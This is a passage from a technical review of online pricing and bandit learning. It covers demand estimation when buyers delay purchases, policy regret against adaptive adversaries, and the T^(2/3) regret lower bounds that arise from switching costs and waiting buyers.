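The seller can also make the estimate without tracing arrivals. Sales at the top price include no delayed purchases, and average sales over all days equal demand at the bottom price, since everyone willing to pay that much eventually buys. A similar count of the customers who meet the middle price first gives demand at that price. In market B, total daily sales per 100 new visitors would average 97.5 at $8, 61.5 at $9 and 30 at $10. The estimate is 2q × (97.5 + 30 − 2 × 61.5), where q is the probability of each discount, which again gives 3 customers per dollar.

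For this to work, Wu and colleagues need a long experiment, small price gaps, and buyers who know the odds and are too small to affect prices. Demand may vary from day to day, as long as its average settles down and the demand curve is smooth near p. Buyers may believe anything about what happens after the experiment, because those beliefs hardly affect what they do when the experiment is long.

The three-price estimate still works if buyers don't notice the pattern and never delay a purchase, because they then behave like buyers with γ = 0. It can fail if buyers misjudge the odds, learn them gradually or react to a striking discount, because the distortion in the upper drop may then no longer be twice that in the lower one.

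Waiting can make a small price gap act like a much larger one. In market B the posted prices span only $2, from $8 to $10, but customers behave as if they spanned $11. A real demand curve is unlikely to be straight over such a range, and the correction wrongly counts some of the curve's bend as an effect of waiting.

### Less bias, more noise

Wu and colleagues test the estimates on two simulated products priced at $8, the candy and a pack of Diet Coke. Each experiment lasts 500 periods, with 500 new buyers in each. The true slopes are 4.2 points per dollar for candy and 11.9 for Diet Coke, where a point is 1% of visitors. The figures below are typical errors over 1,000 repetitions (root mean squared error, which combines bias with chance variation) when neighbouring prices are 80 cents apart.

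| Product | γ | Two prices, same-day sales | Three prices, total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet Coke | 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Diet Coke | 0.7 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Diet Coke | 0.9 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| Candy | 0.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Candy | 0.7 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Candy | 0.9 | 17.8 | 13.1 |

Adding a third price helps when buyers are patient or demand is steep, because it then removes a large bias. Otherwise, the extra noise outweighs the gain. At realistic price gaps, the third price removes only part of the bias. For Diet Coke at γ = 0.8, the three-price estimate still overstates the slope by 3.5 to 8.3 points, depending on the gap. Wu and colleagues suggest running small pilots of both designs to see whether the difference between them justifies using the third price.

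Every typical error for candy in the table is larger than the slope, which is a poor result for an experiment with 250,000 visitors. Much of the noise arises because the formulas divide sales at each price by the expected number of days at that price instead of the actual number. With two equally likely prices, each is used on about 250 of the 500 days, give or take 11. That variation alone causes an error of about 7 points per dollar, close to the error in the simulations when nobody waits. Dividing by the actual number would remove most of this noise and make the case for staying with two prices much weaker, at least for a seller that can trace arrivals.

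### A learning seller that mistakes waiting for weak demand

A biased estimate does more damage when an algorithm keeps acting on it. Mohammadi's simulated florist learns by posterior sampling. It assigns a probability to each candidate market, from weak to strong. It then draws one market at random according to those probabilities, posts the discount that would be best in that market, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing what customers do.

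A customer who would gain u by buying the bouquet and vase together compares u with φ × (u + the improvement she expects in the discount), where φ, like γ, measures patience. She waits if u is less than φ/(1 − φ) times the expected improvement. This rule has the same form as the one in Wu and colleagues, but her expectations are simpler because she waits only for a better recent discount to return. Half of those who wait come back in the next period.

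Recording waits as refusals does lasting harm only when enough customers wait. Suppose the seller is trying to learn whether 60% or 40% of visitors would buy, and the true rate is 60%. If 10% of would-be buyers wait, the recorded rate is 54%, which is still closer to 60%, and with enough data the seller settles on the right answer. If more than one in six wait, the recorded rate falls below 50%, and the seller eventually becomes certain of the wrong answer. For example, if 20% wait, the recorded rate is 48%, which is closer to 40%.

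Mohammadi proves that such a tipping point exists when the discount plan is fixed, and calculates it at 27.5% for the florist's plan in a weak market. In simulations, the seller's beliefs stayed correct until between 32% and 45% of would-be buyers waited. A seller that keeps learning and changing its discounts is misled sooner. After 300 seasons, a version that draws one candidate per season assigned the true market a probability of 0.98 when φ was 0.6, 0.33 when φ was 0.9, and zero when φ was 0.99. The lost probability goes to weaker markets.

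If the florist keeps the same discount all season, its beliefs stay correct however patient customers are. The table shows the florist's earnings under each approach in the weak market, as a share of what a fully informed seller would earn if nobody waited.

| Patience φ | Discount varies within the season | One discount all season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.6 | 98.3% | 94.1% |
| 0.9 | 80.1% | 94.1% |
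| 0.99 | 69.4% | 94.1% |

Wrong beliefs about demand cause only part of the loss. When φ is 0.9, a seller that knows demand exactly but ignores waiting earns 85.4%, because its varying discounts also lead customers to wait.

In the strong market, the best plan uses a single discount, but experimenting can still be expensive when customers are extremely patient. A visitor to a strong market would always buy something, so one recorded refusal rules out every strong candidate on the list. With φ = 0.99 and a fresh draw in each period, no customer waited in 137 of 200 runs, and the seller lost nothing. In the other 63, an early wait was recorded as a refusal and eliminated the true candidate, and revenue settled at 92.2% of the best possible.

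In the weak market, a single discount is worth its 5.9% cost only when customers are patient. Mohammadi suggests watching for a rise in bundle purchases by returning customers after the discount falls.

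## Opponents who react: why ordinary regret misleads

In the coin-flip market, where every buyer has value 1 and can wait a day, EXP3 drifts towards the price that earns half as much. Its √T regret bound still holds, since the bound allows payoffs to depend on past actions. But low regret, as bandit theory usually defines it, can accompany very poor earnings when the opponent reacts. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) traced this problem to the benchmark used to define regret and proposed a replacement called policy regret.

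In this model, the opponent makes a plan in advance. For each round t, the plan gives the learner's payoff r_t(x_1, …, x_t), between 0 and 1, for every possible sequence of actions up to that round. The plan can include any reaction, such as "if the seller charges $5 on Monday, pay nothing on Tuesday", so planning ahead doesn't weaken the opponent. Such an opponent is called an adaptive adversary, or an oblivious one if the payoff in each round depends only on that round's action x_t.

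### Two benchmarks

Let X_1, X_2, … be the actions the learner actually plays, and let y be a single fixed action. In terms of revenue, the two measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | max over y of E[ Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_(t−1), **y**) ] − E[ Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] |
| Policy regret | max over y of Σ r_t(**y, …, y, y**) − E[ Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] |

Ordinary regret and policy regret both subtract what the learner earned from what an alternative action y would have earned. Ordinary regret replaces only the learner's current action with y, so the opponent still reacts to the learner's actual past actions. No seller could charge y this way, because customers react to the prices they see. Policy regret instead uses what y would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary, which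 does not react to the learner's actions.

Suppose a seller in the coin-flip market posts a price of 1/2 every day and earns 1/2 per day. Raising the price to 1 on any single day would have sold nothing that day, because the visitor would have waited a day. Ordinary regret is computed from such one-day changes, so it is zero. But a price of 1 every day would have earned 1 per day, so the policy regret over T days is T/2.

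A learner can even lower its ordinary regret by damaging the benchmark. Suppose a price of $99 offends customers so much that nobody buys anything the next day at any price. A seller who posts $99 every day earns nothing after the first day. Any other price would also have earned nothing on those days, since each followed a day at $99. The seller's ordinary regret is therefore at most one day's revenue, however long this goes on. Arora and colleagues say that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad" and give the general form of this example.

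### A first move that cannot be undone

Policy regret is the more sensible measure, but no algorithm can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, let y be an action that the learner plays first with some probability p above zero. The adversary gives every action the same reward in round 1. From round 2 on, it gives a reward of 0 in every round if the first action was y, and 1 if it was anything else.

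With probability p, the learner earns nothing after round 1, while always playing any other action would earn 1 in every later round. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), so it grows in proportion to T. With ten prices to choose from, the learner must open with one of them at least a tenth of the time, so on average it can lose a tenth of the revenue available after round 1. If its first price is predictable, it can lose all of that revenue. Its ordinary regret is zero in either case, because from round 2 on every action earns the same reward.

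More data cannot help here. A learner that opened with y gets a payoff of 0 in every round and learns nothing about the payoffs it has missed. Even if it knew the adversary's whole plan on the second day, it could not recover those payoffs, because only its first action mattered. The obstacle in Wu and colleagues' two-price experiment is easier to overcome, because a third price supplies the missing information.

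An adversary who never forgets the first move is also harder to handle than the buyers Rawat describes, who misreport their personal details to get a lower price. A seller who takes those details at face value has linear regret, but one who corrects for the misreporting gets back to regret of order √T. No such correction exists against an adversary who never forgets. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove the same for Markov games, in which each round is itself a game of several steps. Their opponent remembers how the learner played the first round.

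An adversary can also defeat a particular algorithm by predicting it. EXP3's probabilities follow from its past draws and payoffs, so an opponent who sees both can compute them. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who sets the loss on each action equal to the probability EXP3 currently gives it. The version of EXP3 that works with losses divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw, so its estimate for the drawn action is always 1, and that action's weight always shrinks by the same factor. More probable actions are drawn more often, so their weights shrink more often, until all actions are equally likely. With ten actions, EXP3 then loses about 1/10 per round.

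Any fixed action would do much better against this opponent. If the learner played one action throughout, the opponent's copy of EXP3 would keep cutting that action's weight, so the action's probability, which is also its loss, would fall to nearly zero.

### Opponents who forget

Both of these opponents remember all of the learner's past actions. An adversary has memory m if the payoff in a round depends only on the current action and the m before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0. A switching cost, which is a charge for changing actions, needs memory 1 because it depends on whether the current action differs from the previous one. Bounded memory lets a learner recover from mistakes, since after m rounds of a new action, earlier actions no longer affect the payoff.

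Arora and colleagues use this to turn an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. Their mini-batch reduction groups the rounds into batches of τ rounds each. The learner chooses τ, which is separate from the number of days a buyer can wait.

1. Cut the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of a batch, ask the bandit algorithm for one action.
3. Play that action in every round of the batch.
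4. At the end, report the average payoff to the algorithm as if it came from a single round.

The algorithm thus plays only T/τ rounds and knows nothing of the batches. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The term τR(T/τ) is the ordinary regret from learning. The algorithm's regret over T/τ rounds is R(T/τ), and each of those rounds stands for τ real ones. The term Tm/τ accounts for the opponent's memory. In the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch, so each payoff can differ by up to 1 from what the same action would have earned if it had always been played. After that, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the payoffs are exactly those of the fixed action. There are T/τ batches, so the total error is at most Tm/τ. The final τ covers any rounds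 left over at the end.

Longer batches reduce the regret caused by the opponent's memory but leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. With R(J) = √J, memory 1 and a million rounds, the bound is as follows.

| Batch length τ | Cost of learning | Cost of memory | Total, including τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 103,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 33,600 |
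| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 110,100 |

Learning contributes √(Tτ) to the regret and memory contributes T/τ. Both equal T^(2/3) when τ = T^(1/3). Batching therefore turns a √T rate into T^(2/3), which later work proved to be the best possible in general. If the original algorithm has regret T^q, batching gives T^(1/(2−q)). For example, a seller who may choose any price between 0 and 1 faces a rate of T^(2/3), which batching raises to T^(3/4). Feldman and colleagues get the same rate for window buyers when prices are continuous.

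For EXP3 with K actions, the bound is about (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m as long as its batches are longer than m, but knowing m can make the bound much lower. With ten actions and a million rounds, Arora and colleagues prescribe batches of about 18 rounds. Against an opponent with memory 12, two thirds of each batch may then be contaminated, and the bound is about 708,000 out of a possible 1,000,000. A learner who knew that m was 12 could use batches of about 150 rounds and lower the bound to about 236,000.

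The same method works with a benchmark that may change its action a few times, such as the best price for each season. If the benchmark can change s times, the last term of the bound becomes (s + 1)τ, provided the underlying algorithm can compete with such a benchmark.

Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, give an algorithm whose policy regret bound grows more slowly with the opponent's memory, m. The algorithm usually plays the action it currently favours, but at random moments it plays some action m times in a row to measure it. Its policy regret is of order (mK ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Making the opponent's memory eight times longer doubles this bound, whereas it multiplies the EXP3 bound above by up to eight.

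### Window buyers as an opponent with a short memory

The adversary in the lower-bound proof punishes the learner forever for its first move. Window buyers can't do this, because each sees only a limited number of prices and then leaves.

If no buyer can wait more than M days, a day's revenue depends only on the prices from M days before to M days after. In Feldman and colleagues' model, the seller announces prices M days ahead, so these are the last 2M + 1 prices it has published. If each newly published price counts as an action, the buyers together form an adversary with memory 2M. The buyers' values and windows can follow any pattern, however unfavourable to the seller, but each price stops affecting revenue after a known time.

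The benchmark in this model is the revenue from posting the same price every day, with buyers responding to that price, so it is already the benchmark that policy regret uses. An anonymous reviewer of Feldman and colleagues' paper asked them to put this connection "front and center".

A seller who knows M can measure how a fixed price performs without interference from earlier prices. A new price takes effect M days after the seller chooses it, because the prices for those days are already public. The last buyers who saw an old price then take another M days to buy or leave. If the seller ignores the revenue from these 2M days, every remaining sale in the batch is one that the new price would have made had it always been in force. The algorithm that picks the prices then faces, in effect, an oblivious adversary.

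Window buyers break one assumption of the general reduction, that a round pays at most 1. If six earlier buyers have waited for today's low price, seven buyers may pay today. Scaling the payoffs down to at most 1 would multiply the regret by about M. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by adding up revenue over the whole batch. The number of buyers who can pay during a batch's counted days is at most the number of days in the batch, so average daily revenue is at most 1 even though a single day can bring in far more.

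The seller has to know M, which is a limitation. Another reviewer noted that if the seller asks buyers how long they can wait, they may have a reason to lie. Forward-looking buyers are even harder to handle because they have no fixed window. The reduction is useful against them only if each batch lasts longer than their memory of earlier prices.

### When the two regrets conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that it can be impossible for one algorithm to have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. The paper's example has only two actions and fits a shop with a regular price and a high price.

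Customers trust the shop if it has charged the regular price on each of the last two days. When they trust it, the regular price earns 1/2 and the high price earns 1. When they don't, the shop earns nothing, whatever it charges. So if the shop charges the high price while customers trust it, it earns 1 that day and nothing for at least the next two days.

| What the shop charges | Revenue per day | Ordinary regret per day | Policy regret per day |
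|---|---|---|---|
| Regular every day | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Regular, regular, high, repeated | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| High every day | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The steady shop earns the most but has the worst ordinary regret, because on every day a secret switch to the high price would have doubled its revenue. To keep ordinary regret low, a shop must charge the high price nearly every time customers trust it. It then earns at most 1/3 per day, so its policy regret is at least about T/6. The repeated pattern in the table shows that the 2018 paper's proof goes too far in concluding that a shop with low ordinary regret must earn almost nothing. Even so, a shop cannot have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret.

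The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 0.2 per round if both defect and 0.6 if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's last move. A learner with low ordinary regret has to defect almost always, because defecting is better in any single round, so it gets about 0.2 per round. It would have gotten 0.6 by always cooperating.

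This also shows that plain EXP3 can have high policy regret without batches, a question Arora and colleagues left open in 2012. Tit-for-tat has a memory of only one round, yet EXP3 defects against it because EXP3 has low ordinary regret. In batches of 100 rounds, the learner sees payoffs of about 0.6 from cooperating and about 0.2 from defecting, so it learns to cooperate.

### When they agree

The conflict disappears if the opponent reacts slowly. Arora and colleagues (2018) study two players who each pursue their own interest using a "stable" learning algorithm. A stable algorithm's choices barely change if its last m observations are different. EXP3 is stable because its probabilities move by roughly 1/√T per round, so m different observations shift them by about m/√T, or m√T in total over T rounds. If both players have low ordinary regret and use stable algorithms, both also have low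 policy regret.

Buyers who wait do not fit this condition, because one low price in a window is enough to change a buyer's decision completely. Even for slow opponents, the result is weaker than it looks, because the 2018 paper measures policy regret by replacing only the last m actions and leaving the earlier ones as the learner played them. Two EXP3 players in the prisoner's dilemma therefore have low policy regret by this measure, although they end up defecting and getting 0.2 each. The measure does not capture a gradual move towards cooperation, which would take far longer than m rounds.

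When every player has low ordinary regret, the average pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action if the others carried on as before. According to the paper, when every player has low policy regret, play approaches a "policy equilibrium", in which no player would gain from such a switch once the others had reacted to it. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but not vice versa.

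Liu and colleagues object to assuming that opponents hardly respond to recent moves and to using a fixed action as the benchmark. They also consider bounded memory too restrictive when both sides react. Even if a player remembers only one round, an early move can have lasting effects, because the player's reply affects the other side's next move, and so on. Their alternative, Repeated Policy Regret, compares the learner with strategies that can react to the history of play and change over time. They prove that low regret of this kind is still impossible in general unless both the opponent and the benchmark have limited memory and the benchmark changes slowly, so the new measure doesn't avoid the linear lower bound.

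### Opponents with a fixed rule

The T^(2/3) rate applies to opponents with short memories whose payoffs can also change arbitrarily between rounds. If the opponent always reacts by the same rule, a learner can study that rule. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain policy regret of order √T in Markov games when the opponent has bounded memory, follows an unchanging rule, and responds similarly to similar behaviour. If an opponent with bounded memory can change its rule at will in these games, the number of rounds needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of steps in each game.

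*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which the learner sees only part of what is happening. The algorithm keeps a list of all models of the game and the opponent that fit the data so far. It picks the most favourable model and plays the best strategy for it until the model no longer fits the data or a time limit runs out. The limit doubles with each attempt, so the learner rarely changes strategy, and the opponent's memory adds only a term proportional to m log T to the regret. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate, even against an opponent with no memory.

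The same paper covers opponents whose memory fades geometrically, so that each past round counts for a fixed fraction less than the one after it. A shopper who gradually forgets last year's sales fits this model better than one where memory ends on a particular day.

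## Why two prices are enough to make learning slow

Batching protects a learner against an opponent with a short memory, but it raises regret from order √T to order T^(2/3). Feldman and colleagues prove that this increase is unavoidable for window buyers. Even with only two prices, 1/2 and 1, and buyers who wait at most one extra day, every algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) on some sequence of buyers.

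Kleinberg and Leighton found the same rate for a seller who may choose any price between 0 and 1, but Koren and colleagues point out that the causes differ. Kleinberg and Leighton's seller learns slowly because it has too many prices to search, and it would achieve a √T rate with only two. Waiting buyers slow learning even with two prices, because the seller loses money whenever it lowers the price. The proof starts with a learner who incurs a penalty for changing actions, then constructs buyers who impose such a penalty on the seller.

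### A gap that only a switch reveals

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions and loses 1 each time it switches. Work on this problem usually counts losses instead of payoffs. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) let the losses of both actions follow the same random walk, moving up or down together by a random step of typical size 1 each round. One action's loss is always lower by a small gap ε, and the adversary tosses a coin at the start to decide which action that is.

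While a learner stays with one action, the losses it observes follow a random walk that looks the same whether or not that action has the lower loss. When it switches, the observed loss changes by the usual random step plus or minus ε, the gap between the two actions. Each switch therefore gives one measurement of the gap, with an error of about 1. Detecting the gap takes about 1/ε² switches, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01.

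If the losses were independent from round to round, the learner could play one action for a long time, switch once to the other, and compare the averages. Here the walk typically moves by about 100 over 10,000 rounds, so a difference of 0.01 between two long averages would be too small to detect.

The learner can pay for enough switches to find the better action, or it can stop looking and risk being stuck with the worse one. For a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the costs are:

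| Gap ε | Cost of finding the better action (1/ε²) | Cost of not finding it (εT) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The adversary chooses the gap ε that maximizes the smaller of the learner's two losses. The losses are equal at this gap, ε = T^(-1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit problem, switching adds no loss, so the learner can look for a gap of 0.01 without losing too much, and the worst gap is only about 1/√T.

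The theorem that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derive from this argument puts the regret at T^(2/3)/40 or more, which is 250 for a million rounds.

### Keeping the losses between 0 and 1

Bandit theory normally assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, but a walk of a million steps of size 1 typically ends about 1,000 from where it began. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) objected that the T^(2/3) rate might be an artefact of these huge losses. Smaller steps alone would not settle the matter, because keeping a million-step walk within a range of about 1 would require steps of about 0.001. A single switch would then reveal a gap of 0.01, which is ten times the size of a typical step.

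Dekel and colleagues solve this with a multi-scale random walk. In an ordinary walk, each round's level is the previous round's level plus a new random step. In the multi-scale walk, the step is added to the level of some earlier round, called the parent. The parent's number is the round's number in binary with the last 1 changed to 0. Round 7 is 111, so its parent is 110, or round 6. The parent of round 6 is round 4 (100), whose parent is the starting point. The level in round 7 is therefore the sum of only three steps, and no level in the first million rounds is the sum of more than 20. With suitably small steps, the losses almost never leave the range from 0 to 1.

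The disadvantage is that the learner can now learn more from a switch. Comparing a round with its parent gives information about the gap if the learner played different actions in the two. Rounds 5 and 6 both have round 4 as their parent, so a learner that switches after round 4 and stays with the new action gets two measurements from one switch.

| How losses vary over a million rounds | Most steps in one round's level | Most measurements from one switch |
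|---|---|---|
| Independent in each round | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary random walk | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Multi-scale random walk | 20 | 20 |

Both numbers for the multi-scale walk grow only like log T, so the T^(2/3) rate still holds up to a logarithmic factor. For k actions, Dekel and colleagues prove that regret is at least k^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T).

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) shows that the logarithmic factor is necessary, with a best achievable regret rate of (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. With two actions and a million rounds, the 2013 lower bound on regret is only about 6, and the 2026 bound is about 10. These results establish how fast regret must grow, but they are far too loose to estimate a particular shop's losses.

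Lowering the switching cost reduces regret less than proportionally. If each switch costs c, finding the better action adds c/ε² to the regret, and the same balancing gives a total regret of order c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Cutting c to one eighth therefore only halves the regret.

Dekel and colleagues also use this result to show that any algorithm whose ordinary regret is of order √T can be forced to change actions about T times, ignoring logarithmic factors. EXP3's frequent price changes, which are so costly when customers wait, are therefore necessary to guarantee the √T rate.

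### When the learner sees every payoff

A learner with full feedback sees the loss of every action after each round, so it can compare two actions without switching between them. *Follow the Lazy Leader*, a full-feedback algorithm that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues discuss, makes only about √T switches, so its regret stays at order √T even with switching costs. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) restates the contrast for N actions, giving regret of order √(T log N) with full feedback, with or without switching costs, and about N^(1/3) × T^(2/3) with bandit feedback.

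Full feedback no longer suffices against an opponent that can react in other ways. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct an opponent that remembers the last two rounds. The learner's loss in each round is the loss from its previous action, plus a penalty if that action differed from the one before it. The current action doesn't affect the current loss, so every action has the same loss in that round. Seeing all the losses is then no better than seeing one, and regret is again of order T^(2/3).

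The learner in this example would need to know what today's loss would have been if it had acted differently in the past. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) call this counterfactual feedback in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, and report that it brings regret against an opponent with bounded memory back to order √T.

The same paper helps explain which kinds of memory slow learning under bandit feedback. Each action has a value in each round, fixed in advance, and the learner's loss combines the values of its last two actions. If the loss is the smaller or the larger of the two, regret is at least of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If it is their average, or just the previous round's value, regret is of order √T. A shop whose customers all paid their bills a day late could therefore still learn quickly. Window buyers are harder to learn from because they pay the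 lowest price rather than an average.

To see why the minimum is different, suppose the adversary adds an extra loss to one action today and to the other tomorrow, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. A learner that stays with one action incurs the extra loss on only one day, so the minimum of the two days' losses excludes it. A learner that switches incurs it on both days half the time and on neither day otherwise, so the minimum includes it half the time. This acts as a penalty for switching. If the loss were the average of the two days, staying would add half the extra loss and switching would add the same amount in expectation, so there would be no penalty.

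### Buyers who make a price cut expensive

Feldman and colleagues impose a switching cost through the buyers' behavior instead of through extra losses. Their stream contains "real" buyers, who never wait and whose values the seller needs to learn, and noise buyers, who make the seller lose revenue when it cuts the price. Each day a coin toss decides which kind arrives. Half of the noise buyers have value 1/2 and cannot wait, and the other half have value 1 and can wait one day.

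| Today's price | Tomorrow's price | Value 1/2, cannot wait | Value 1, can wait a day | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | either | pays 1/2 | pays 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | pays nothing | pays 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | pays nothing | pays 1/2 tomorrow | 1/4 |

Noise buyers pay an average of 1/2 each at either constant price, so they don't affect which price is better. Lowering the price costs 1/4, and raising it costs nothing.

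The impatient half of the noise buyers is needed to make the two prices earn the same revenue. In the coin-flip market, where every buyer had value 1, a constant price of 1 earned more than a constant price of 1/2. A seller that tried each price for a few weeks would have learned this with a single price change.

A noise buyer arrives on only half of the days, so each price drop costs the seller 1/8 on average. With two prices, drops and rises alternate, so about half of all price changes are drops. Feldman and colleagues assume only a third are, which makes the average cost at least 1/24 per change. Real buyers make up only half of the stream, so this cost is 1/12 relative to the revenue from them. By the c^(1/3) rule, a cost of 1/12 still produces about 44% of the regret that a cost of 1 would.

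Now suppose an algorithm had low regret against buyers who wait. A seller whose buyers never wait, but who pays 1/12 for each price change, could use it as follows.

1. Each day, post the price that the algorithm recommends and see whether the real buyer pays.
2. Toss a coin. If it comes up heads, report the real buyer's payment to the algorithm.
3. If it comes up tails, invent a noise buyer, work out what she would pay and on which day, and report that instead.

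The algorithm cannot distinguish this from a market with waiting buyers, so its regret would be low there. The seller's regret, including the fees, would be at most twice the algorithm's, so it would also be low. If every seller with switching fees must have regret of order T^(2/3), so must every algorithm for waiting buyers.

### From losses to buyers' values

The argument still needs a proof that sellers with switching fees have high regret. The random-walk results cover bandits with two arbitrary actions, but the outcomes at two prices are related. A buyer who pays 1 would also have paid 1/2, and a buyer who refuses 1/2 would also have refused 1. The seller therefore often learns about a price it did not post, without paying the fee to switch to it.

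Enough free information of this kind can bring regret below the T^(2/3) bound. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (Cheng, Zhou and Ji, 2023) studies a learner that can see the losses of some actions it did not play. With a fixed number of actions, up to about T^(2/3) extra observations do not change the rate. Beyond that, B observations reduce regret to about T/√B. Over a million rounds, 100,000 observations would cut regret from about 10,000 to about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If half of a shop's customers revealed what they would have done at the other price, the shop's regret would fall nearly to √T.

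However, even a small gap in feedback is enough to keep the slow rate. Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2019), in *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs*, study learners that always see the losses of certain other actions along with their own. They prove a bound of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, whenever at least one pair of actions do not reveal each other's losses. Two posted prices do not fit that model, because what the seller learns about the other price depends on whether the buyer buys.

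Feldman and colleagues solve the problem by drawing buyers' values at random, so that a buyer's behavior at one price gives no information about the loss attached to the other. They start with a hard sequence in which every loss is 0 or 1. Dekel and colleagues had shown that such sequences exist by using each loss in their random walk as the probability that the new loss is 1. One action represents a price of 1 and the other a price of 1/2. The following rule for drawing values has the properties the proof needs.

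| Loss on price 1 | Loss on price 1/2 | Chance of value 1 | Chance of value 1/2 | Chance of value 0 | Revenue at 1 | Revenue at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At either price, average revenue is 1/2 minus a quarter of the loss on that price. The action with the lower loss is therefore the price with the higher average revenue, and regret in revenue is a quarter of regret in losses.

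The chance of a sale at 1 is 1/2 or 1/4, depending only on the loss attached to that price. If the seller posts 1 and makes a sale, it knows that this buyer would also have paid 1/2. But the sale was equally likely whether the loss on 1/2 was 0 or 1, so the seller learns nothing about that loss. Similarly, if a buyer refuses 1/2, the seller knows that the buyer would also have refused 1, but learns nothing about the loss on 1.

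This also means that a bandit player could run any pricing algorithm without seeing both losses. When the algorithm posts a price of 1, the player chooses the action for 1, sees its loss, and tosses a weighted coin to decide whether a sale happens. The player switches actions only when the algorithm switches prices. A pricing algorithm with low regret, fees included, would therefore give the player low regret too, but the random-walk results rule that out.

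### How regret grows with patience

Feldman and colleagues prove that when buyers' maximum patience τ is at least one day, every pricing algorithm has regret of at least order τ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) on some sequence of buyers. Over a million days, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 if buyers can wait one extra day, 20,000 if they can wait eight, and 30,000 if they can wait 27. With two prices and no waiting, it would be 1,000. The regret of their batching algorithm grows at the same rate in τ and T, so neither the bound nor the algorithm can be improved much.

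The proof for longer patience reduces to the one-day case by treating τ days as one long day with τ similar buyers. There are T/τ long days, each worth τ times as much as a single day, so regret is about τ × (T/τ)^(2/3) = τ^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Feldman and colleagues quote the bandit result without its logarithmic factor. The best possible regret with switching costs is of order (T/log T)^(2/3), so their proof gives the T^(2/3) rate only up to that factor. The comparison with √T barely changes, because T^(2/3) is larger by a factor of T^(1/6), which eventually outgrows any power of log T.

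### Why knowing each buyer's patience does not help

The bound holds even if the seller learns, on the day each buyer arrives, what she will pay and how long she could have waited. This information removes the two recording errors that waiting causes, but the seller still loses money at price drops, and that loss is enough for the proof.

A seller who can see patience can identify some noise buyers, since the real ones never wait, and leave them out of its estimates. But in the reduction, the seller with switching fees invents the noise buyers, so it could give the algorithm all the information about them, including which buyers are noise. The algorithm would still have to change prices to compare them on the real buyers, and each drop would still cost money.

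If the seller knew before setting tomorrow's price that today's buyer could not wait, it could cut that price without losing revenue from today's buyer. But under Feldman and colleagues' rules, the seller publishes tomorrow's price before today's buyer arrives. Earlier buyers' behavior doesn't help the seller predict today's buyer's patience, because a new coin toss decides each buyer's type.

If the seller also learned each buyer's value, it could calculate what that buyer would have paid under any sequence of prices. With this counterfactual feedback, regret would return to order √T.

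### What the proof assumes

The bound applies only to sellers who publish prices in advance. One reviewer of Feldman and colleagues' paper objected that it is therefore "not quite the true lower bound", because a seller might do better by choosing when to reveal prices. The objection is fair, but such a seller would face different buyers, who have to guess tomorrow's price. The theorem does not establish whether a faster rate is possible in that setting.

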